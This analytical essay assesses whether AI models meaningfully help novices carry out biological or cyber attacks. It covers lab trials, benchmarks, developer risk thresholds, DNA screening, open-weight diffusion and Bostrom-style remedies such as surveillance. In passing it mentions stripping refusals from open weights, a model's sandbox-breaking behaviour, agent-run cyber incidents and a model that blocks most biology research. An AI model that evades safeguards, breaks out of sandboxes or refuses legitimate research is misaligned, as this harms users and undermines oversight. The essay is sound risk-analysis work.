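One successful attack with a contagious pathogen might be enough to halve world output, because every infected person can infect others. An attacker using software would have to succeed thousands of times. That is why biology is the usual example of a Type-1 vulnerability, and why Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" needs only a single release. Smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs, who had no immunity, between 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Anthrax, by contrast, rarely passes from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, though cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million.

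Biological defence also takes longer than fixing software. Repairing a serious software flaw and installing the fix takes about ten weeks on average. The first people outside a trial received a covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, and much of the world waited far longer.

### What an attacker needs

A biological attacker needs information about a pathogen, a workable plan, hands-on laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and a way to deliver the pathogen to victims. Language models clearly help with information and planning. They cannot make a supplier sell materials or equipment. They can provide advice on delivery but cannot carry it out. Most of the disagreement is about how much they help with hands-on skill.

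Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, shows that money and intent are not enough to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. It had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and assets usually estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Before the sarin attack, it spent years trying to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and it released the results in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from these releases. The anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines and was harmless to people.

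Sceptics about AI often cite this failure, and it does show how hard the work is. But using a harmless strain looks like a mistake that a knowledgeable adviser would have caught, and AI can now give such advice. It is much less clear that advice would have solved the cult's problems with production and delivery.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI bases the sceptics' case on the number of steps involved. Olvera imagines seven steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance, so the overall chance of success is less than 1%. If AI raised the chance to 95% for two of the steps, the overall chance would reach only about 3%, because the other five would be as hard as before.

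The calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. With three independent tries per step, the chance of completing all seven would be 39%. But a novice who doesn't know what went wrong will probably make the same mistake again, so the tries are not independent. The benefit of extra tries therefore depends largely on whether AI can diagnose failures.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

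*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

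Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no laboratory instruction. They had to work out their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Five tasks used a harmless virus to model the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

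Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

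Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a substantial help. The same model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each of the three core tasks would overstate that gain, giving almost 3.

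The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. On average, they had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards.

### How much the trial rules out

Success rates were much lower than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it cannot show that the effect was zero.

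The trial also bears on a scenario proposed by Righetti, who is one of its senior authors, in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza-like virus. In the trial, the share of participants who finished was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI. The interval for that difference extends to a rise of about 11 points, so the data do not quite rule out a gain of the size he had in mind. But the tasks were easier than the one in his scenario, so even an 11-point gain would not have met his test.

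A real attacker would have a harder time in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and connect the stages. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and might learn to use AI better than the participants who had it, 40% of whom never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

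The trial's main limitation is the age of the models it tested. Companies released four new frontier models while Active Site was running the trial, and several generations have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and they do not claim that the trial proves a late-2026 model is safe. No comparable trial shows that newer models give novices a large gain.

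Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest result comes from the American developer Reflection, which compared how much its model Beam and Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material help. That conclusion is too confident, because the report also describes a small sample with a significant outlier, and the test involved no laboratory work. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

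Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one from Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, in which the AI group seemed to do better. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which an AI company could easily afford. Its author at METR attributes the shortage of such trials to a lack of people who can run them and to release schedules that leave only days or weeks for testing. He proposes running one every six months.

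### Better than virologists on paper

Results are much more alarming on tests that need no laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Three dozen leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22%, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%.

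The novices' score is the most informative of these. Part of the gap between 28% and 61% may reflect newer models, but people also miss much of the information a model can provide when they ask the wrong question or disbelieve the right answer. An AI agent that chose what to check next might miss less. The same study of novices, led by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at Scale AI, covered eight sets of computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The figure in the laboratory was 1.4, which suggests that AI helps far more with analysis than with physical work, although the tasks and measures were different.

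Newer models still struggle with some of the practical reasoning that laboratory work requires. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 149 changes that scientists had made to published methods during real experiments and asked models to make equivalent changes. Claude Opus 5 did best with 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Laboratory scientists make such changes routinely, so a model that outscores virologists at troubleshooting may still give unreliable advice about the next experiment.

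### The developers' own verdicts

In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its leading models as "High" in biology as a precaution. High is the level below Critical and covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model could do this, but it could not rule it out, so it switched on stronger safeguards. The rating therefore reflects the company's uncertainty as well as the model's ability, and is not a finding that novices can now make biological weapons.

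Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It judges that its 2026 models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-2 probably matters more for Bostrom's hypothesis, because vaccines or treatments already exist for many known agents, and killing 15% of humanity would take something far worse than any pandemic of the past century.

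In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the evidence behind Anthropic's latest decision, from November 2026. Teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two demanding design exercises with a 16-hour limit. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model tested. But no team's plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Such opinions are weak evidence, because in the Active Site trial people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while people who had it became less convinced.

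These verdicts also depend on where a company sets its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the definition of the threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of it but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would cross it. The complaint is fair because, without a clear standard, a series of modest improvements could make a model dangerous without the company having to make a decision at any one step.

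CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. One case involved a foreign military laboratory studying a mosquito-borne virus (Barmann 2026, *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*). These scientists were trained and had institutional backing, so the cases provide little evidence about novices. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started or run a biological weapons project by itself.

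### Is unwritten skill the real barrier?

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words. A scientist may know from the look of a dish that the cells are unhealthy without being able to explain why. Olvera argues that this is why biological weapons programmes have needed teams with decades of experience, and that AI can do little about it. Watching somebody do a task is often better than reading about it, and the Active Site trial offers some support for Olvera's view, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

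Yet the trial also weakens the argument. Experts had expected growing cells to depend more on tacit skill than the other tasks, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the models kept recommending the wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, a co-author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often quickly produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Bad advice is a less durable barrier than a lack of manual skill, because developers are steadily improving the advice.

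People who take the risk more seriously add that a model can help a novice work through repeated failures, and that an attacker may be able to hire skilled people instead of learning the skills. Automated laboratories could make this easier. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the ingredient cost of a protein from $698 to $422 per gram. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* describes the model as running the experiments autonomously, but people still had to keep the laboratory running. Making a harmless protein more cheaply is also very different from making a weapon. If an attacker hires a laboratory, every company involved may ask what the work is for.

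The evidence is thin on both sides, and each side can accuse the other of arguing from ignorance. One can support precaution without believing that today's models are dangerous. METR's post argues that the trial lowered the risk estimate, but still calls for companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. Such safeguards hinder ordinary scientists. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Anthropic's strongest model, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

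### Defences that work whatever AI can do

Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, so a supplier can check the order and the customer before making anything dangerous. Responsible suppliers already do this, but Jason Gammack, who runs one, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks may win the business. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he asks Congress to require screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with the same demand in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

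On 5 November 2026 the US government introduced a policy that will require scientists with federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software tested by NIST, the government's standards institute, verify customers and report suspicious orders. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The main weakness, as the title indicates, is that the policy covers only federal grantees, and a lone attacker is unlikely to be one.

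The policy could still lead suppliers to screen customers it doesn't legally cover, if they find it simpler to screen everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep access to the American market. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that biosecurity experts gave the policy measured praise. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make misuse harder, while Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly.

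The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). As with software fixes, average coverage can mislead, because an attacker needs only one lax supplier. Screening software also needs constant repair, though this part of biological defence can be updated as quickly as other software. In 2025 researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some of it in computer tests, and the companies shipped fixes before the research was published.

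If screening fails, early detection limits the damage. Testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material, for example, could reveal an outbreak sooner. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner would let health authorities start tracing contacts and isolating patients, and vaccine makers start work, when about one twenty-fifth as many people had caught the disease. Detection helps only if somebody acts on it, which is one reason Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more spending on hospitals and vaccines as well as screening.

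Cleaning indoor air can prevent infections before anyone has identified the pathogen, but its effect depends on how many infections happen in the buildings it covers. If each patient infects three others, an outbreak shrinks only when defenders prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Filters that stopped 60% of the infections in buildings where half of all infections happen would prevent 30% of the total, and each patient would still infect 2.1 others. That would slow an epidemic and leave more time for a vaccine. To stop the epidemic, a city would need many more filters, or masks and isolation as well.

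### Compared with cyberattack

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Ease with AI | No significant gain for novices finishing laboratory work with mid-2025 models; newer models untested | Models take over test networks for a few hundred dollars, and unskilled criminals already use AI in real attacks |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Often days or weeks, plus materials and some danger to the attacker | Often minutes and a little computing |
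| Harm from one success | From almost none to millions of deaths or more, if the pathogen spreads | Usually local and repairable; about $10 billion for NotPetya |
| Successes needed for Bostrom's threshold | Possibly one, with an exceptional pathogen | Thousands a year for over a decade, at NotPetya's scale |
| Speed of defence | Months to develop a vaccine and longer to deliver it | Days for well-run companies, over a year for many hospitals |

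AI has so far reduced the difficulty of cyberattacks much more than that of biological attacks, partly because an attacker can rerun a program a thousand times overnight but has to wait for cells to grow. But the difficulty of the work is the world's main protection against biological attack, and if AI removed it, today's defences would be too slow to take its place.

A growing biological threat might also give less warning than a growing cyber threat. If cyberattacks were becoming more destructive, insurers, hospitals and police would probably see losses climb over months or years, and governments could respond. The ability to carry out a biological attack might spread unnoticed until someone used it. A few failed plots would be weak evidence about the next attempt, so laboratory trials are one of the few ways to measure the danger in advance. The only large trial tested models that are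 now more than a year old.

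## Can the danger be contained, and at what price?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI gives most customers a more restricted version of GPT-6 Astra than the one it tested on writing exploits. These limits protect people only until someone else publishes a model that is equally good at breaking into computers. If that takes years, restricting access could be a remedy in itself, but if it takes months, the restriction mainly gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

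### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and developers find ways to train with fewer calculations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of this. More people can afford to train a model of a given standard (the access effect), and the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead (the performance effect).

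In the formula p = f(i), i is the money spent on computing power, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f describes how efficiently money turns into performance. As f improves, a developer can get the same performance for less money, or better performance for the same money.

Suppose that a dangerous hacking skill appears only in models above a certain level of capability. The company that spends the most on training reaches that level first. Some years later a mid-sized company can train such a model, and eventually an individual can, though by then the biggest spender has a much stronger one. The first dangerous model will therefore probably belong to one of a few large companies, which a government can watch, but later ones could belong to almost anyone.

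The cost of matching an AI capability can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling nearly fourfold each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of 3.5 a year, a rival needs about $8 million after two years, $670,000 after four and $54,000 after six. Nobody knows whether the cost of matching today's models will fall this quickly, but it would have to fall far more slowly for a capability to stay with a few companies for decades.

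The leaders' advantage also shrinks once models can do a task perfectly, because a better model can then only do it faster or more cheaply. Both Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run they completed, so a rival that caught up with them would be just as dangerous to a similar network. Leaders may keep an advantage against stronger defences. They can also run more copies at once, which would help a defender who has a lot of code to search.

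The model starts from the assumption that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. In practice they can also rent, download or steal one. If one developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. Some dangerous models may also need little computing power. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. A government that watched only the largest training runs could miss a biological tool of that size.

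### How long is the head start?

Epoch AI has put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. AISI found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro's weaker results on AISI's 32-step network suggest that open-weight models have more trouble matching closed ones on longer attacks.

Those comparisons predate Astra. If the gap were the same for Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027, four to seven months after OpenAI began releasing it. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects an equivalent during 2027, which allows for a gap of up to 16 months. The longer gap is plausible because Mythos Preview and Astra were unusually large advances, and rivals may need more time to repeat them.

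Someone who downloads a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A criminal can rent a powerful server long before then, but a worm that has to run its model on victims' computers may be limited for longer, because those computers need suitable processors.

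Running costs also fall. The median cost of taking over Zero Energy fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who can wait will therefore pay less, as well as having wider access.

A head start of four months, or about 120 days, gives some defenders enough time to fix a serious flaw. Writing and installing a patch takes about 69 days at the average organisation, but about 505 at the average hospital. Even if the head start lasted seven months, the average hospital would still be exposed for nearly ten months after it ended.

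### Restricted access and open weights

Restricted access lets a developer choose its first customers, monitor how they use the model and withdraw their access. This helps against cyberattack, because software makers can search their own code for flaws before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic has found no cyber misuse of Mythos so far. But the protection depends on the developer's security. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights, and the developer could not switch off a stolen copy.

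Anyone who has the weights of an open model can train it to stop refusing. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to undo, and it may work for specialised virology, which a programming assistant doesn't need. It is much less promising for hacking, because a model that had never learned how software fails would program poorly.

Regulators could set tiers for releasing model weights, based on how dangerous each model is, instead of allowing or banning all open release. Developers could publish a model freely if tests showed little dangerous ability. They would delay the public release of stronger models for a fixed period while defenders used them, and give the most dangerous models only to vetted researchers. Pilz and colleagues favour something like this restricted access for advanced models, because publishing weights is irreversible.

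For cyberattack, the middle tier would probably be the most useful. It would give defenders a predictable deadline, and a six-month delay would cover the 69 days that an average organisation needs. The tests would have to measure how much a model adds to what people can already download, because holding back one model does little if an equally capable one is freely available. A national rule would also have to deal with foreign developers. If the United States delayed a model for a year and a Chinese company published an equally capable one after four months, American defenders would have only four months.

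Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open release in a 2024 letter. He argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models, that hostile states would probably steal closed ones anyway, and that wide access lets large institutions use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check. In 2025 he added that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

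His point about large institutions applies to an organisation like Mozilla, which can find and fix flaws in its own software. It applies much less to a project with two volunteers, who may have no computing budget and no time to read the results. Still, open models help some defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending plans of its network to an outside company, and security researchers can use one for legitimate work that a closed model might refuse.

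The history of earlier flaw-finding tools gives some support for openness. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became a core part of defence because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. But today's AI agents can also plan and carry out a break-in, which those tools did not do, so this history is only partly reassuring about models like Astra.

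### Stop the spread, or use the delay?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues for non-proliferation together with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious actors. In Toner's description of their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure their weights against theft, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with attacks.

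Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that the world isn't ready to stop them reliably. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to prevent access indefinitely.

Her argument depends on what a policy is trying to control. The most advanced systems at any moment need enormous amounts of computing, so a rule about them has to cover only a few systems. But a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack the power grid, has to cover more systems every year as the ability gets cheaper. Export controls on chips may limit who can build the largest computing clusters, but they can't stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement.

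She compares this with a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, encourage companies to build the newest models into defensive products, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Recovery plans deserve more attention than they usually get, because an attack must keep output down for years to reach Bostrom's threshold. These plans would also help after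 attacks that don't use AI.

She supports delaying open releases by months or years, so she and advocates of non-proliferation could agree on much short-term policy. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which would lengthen the buffer by letting preparation start earlier. If a developer could warn hospitals a year before a new hacking ability appeared, and the ability took seven months to reach open models, the hospitals would have 19 months to prepare instead of seven. That would just cover the 505 days in the earlier example.

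Toner doesn't promise that this will work. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Infrastructure may also be too hard to repair in time, and several threats could arrive together. These are good reasons to keep some control over access, but they don't make indefinite control more feasible.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. For example, a city that can run its water system by hand has adapted, even if every criminal has access to Astra.

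Kapoor and Narayanan add a political objection to non-proliferation. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. Independent tests before release would be fairly modest by this standard. A serious attempt to stop dangerous models from spreading would require much more extraordinary measures, including limits on open weights and perhaps a licence for each new model. As models got cheaper, the government would have to keep extending its control.

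They cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, because criminals might use the software to hide. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, ordinary people would have been easier to hack. But the comparison is limited, because encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that writes working exploits can be used for attack as directly as for defence.

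Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically difficult too. A government can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but preparing thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They think the US government is bad at this kind of work. Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws shows that a delay achieves little when too few people are available to make the repairs.

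For cyberattack, the evidence favours short restrictions with heavy spending on repair. A permanent ban would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can copy. Unrestricted release on the first day would deny defenders the 69 days that even an average one needs for repairs. The case for longer restrictions is stronger in biology, where one attack could do irreparable harm and defences take much longer to put in place.

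### Bostrom's first two remedies

Bostrom lists four general ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, which means changing it so that a dangerous technology doesn't lead to devastation. People could restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two can offer only limited protection. The last two would end the semi-anarchic default condition.

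Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping almost all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make bombs easier to build.

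An equivalent for AI-enabled cyberattack is harder to find. Developers could choose not to train models specifically to attack, and they could agree to pause when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. But models would still get better at attacking as they got better at programming in general, and few companies will stop improving their programming tools. Pilz and colleagues add that a joint pause is likely to work only while few developers have the capability, so a pause would be most useful just after the first company discovers the capability.

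Changing people's motives might do little to reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, even though these depend on a tiny number of people. Bostrom suggests that halving this group, the apocalyptic residual, might plausibly reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be. One attacker might be enough to devastate civilisation, or it might take thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely.

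Suppose that 1,000 people would use a new weapon, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the number of attackers to 500 prevents the devastation only if it would have taken more than 500. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 500 to 1,000 is about a tenth of the range from 1 to 1,000, so the risk falls by about 10%. If a million people would use the weapon, and the number needed were spread in the same way between one and a million, halving the attackers would reduce the risk by about 5%.

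This result concerns the chance of devastation, not the total amount of harm. At today's level of destructiveness, the damage from cyberattacks is roughly the sum of many separate incidents, so halving the number of equally capable attackers would cut it by about half. Most known attackers want money or secrets, and many fear prison, so arrests, sanctions and making ransoms harder to collect could reduce ordinary cybercrime substantially. These measures would hardly affect someone who wanted to destroy civilisation and didn't expect to survive.

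Bostrom thinks influencing people's motives is more useful while only a small group can use a technology. For example, laboratories can screen job applicants while a technique still requires rare skills and equipment. AI developers have a similar opportunity to vet the first users of a restricted model until an open-weight equivalent appears.

### Build the defences first

Bostrom also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order of invention matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives a year before a new disease than a year after.

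He admits that the principle makes no sense in his original urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. So he suggests imagining balls whose textures give some clue to their colour, with elastic bands connecting some of them so that pulling out one drags others along. AI for programming is a good example of a connected ball, because better tools for building software bring better tools for attacking it.

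In cybersecurity, attack and defence draw on the same models, so the principle has to be applied mainly through the choice of which products to release and when. A developer can release a service that repairs code before it releases a general agent that could attack other people's code. Governments can pay for programming tools that prevent whole classes of flaw, and for spare equipment and manual controls in power stations. Developers and governments can take these steps without knowing exactly which model will first be dangerous.

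Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has developed a programme he calls "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without making them depend on a powerful central authority. These include secure software and hardware, as well as physical protection against disease.

His programme differs from some other ways of favouring defence in its emphasis on decentralisation. A central service that inspects everyone's messages for malware might protect users well, but its operator could spy on them. Software that is safe by design protects its user without anyone having to decide who deserves protection. It also keeps working if the government is hostile or the company that made it disappears.

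Buterin's approach seems well suited to cyberattack, where a good fix costs almost nothing to copy. But somebody still has to install it, and a small organisation that leaves this to a large provider gives up some of the independence Buterin wants. Bostrom warns that defence-first development isn't enough by itself if protection remains much harder to develop than destruction, or if attackers keep the advantage even when technology is fully mature.

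### The price of watching everyone

If a weapon is easy to make and no protection against it exists, Bostrom thinks states would have to stop people while they were still preparing to use it. He illustrates this with a surveillance system whose names are deliberately Orwellian. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. When AI software detects something suspicious in the recordings, an officer watches and may send the police.

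If worldwide surveillance cost about $140 a person a year, the total for 8 billion people would be $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of global output. Bostrom argues that it might save money by preventing ordinary crime. His estimate leaves out the value of lost privacy and assumes that the system works as intended.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass destruction, which is 8,000 people worldwide, and the software identifies all of them. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year, it will produce 8 million false alarms a year, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Officers could dismiss many of them after a brief look, but they would need to be right almost every time. The pressure to act on weak evidence would grow after an attack. In the "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom expects that the public would probably support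 jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter once a few great cities had been destroyed.

Cameras would catch some cybercriminals. Bostrom observes that the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption if they could see everything people typed and read. AI agents make cameras less useful, because a person can type a short instruction and leave the agent to send thousands of commands that never appear on a screen. Legitimate security testers also do much of what criminals do, so an observer would need to know whether the target's owner had agreed to the test.

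Watching computers would be more practical than watching people. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies could verify their customers, monitor suspicious activity and find ways to shut down a harmful model quickly. These measures might have caught a group as large as the 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident, which needed a great deal of computing power, but they would miss an attacker who used a small model at home. The Toronto worm's model fitted on a single graphics processor, so monitoring every computer that could run it would include a large number of private machines.

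Because a vulnerability might give little warning, a government might have to build the Panopticon before anyone knew it was necessary. It could leave the system mostly unused, but Bostrom concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and showing each body only the information it needs. He leaves open how well this would work.

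### One government for the world?

Preventive policing has to work almost everywhere if a single attack can kill billions. Bostrom argues that a state that refused to police its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would then endanger everyone. He pairs policing with global governance partly for this reason and partly because states can themselves be the danger, as in his "safe first strike" scenario.

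Cyberattacks are easier to contain in one respect, because partial cooperation between countries still helps when the harm comes from many separate attacks. If countries hosting 80% of attackers stopped 90% of those attackers, and none moved elsewhere, the total number of attackers would fall by 72% even if the other countries did nothing. The reduction would be smaller in practice because some attackers would move or rent servers abroad.

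Governments are also among the most capable attackers, as NotPetya showed. A government that uses attack tools has a reason to resist strict international controls on them. Controls aimed only at criminals and terrorists may be easier to agree on. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by such groups.

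International agreements to limit dangerous technologies have a mixed record. Bostrom notes that the nuclear powers spent more than $10 trillion on their arsenals during the Cold War and achieved only limited disarmament, although the danger was well known. Countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Limits on AI would be harder to enforce, because inspectors could look for the factories that made those chemicals, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret.

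### Who controls the controllers?

The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Maxwell Tabarrok object that concentrated power may be more dangerous than the technologies it is supposed to control. If a world government with total surveillance made a mistake, no other state would be free to avoid it, and the government's opponents would have nowhere to organise or escape to. Governments have also killed far more people than terrorists have, so a world government created to stop a few murderous individuals could leave everyone defenceless if its own officials turned to murder.

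Bostrom recognises much of this. He writes that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology captured it. He also describes a Type-2a vulnerability in which rulers devastate civilisation by killing their own populations. Today that would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but a centralised AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints, in which case the tools built to stabilise one vulnerability would help to create another.

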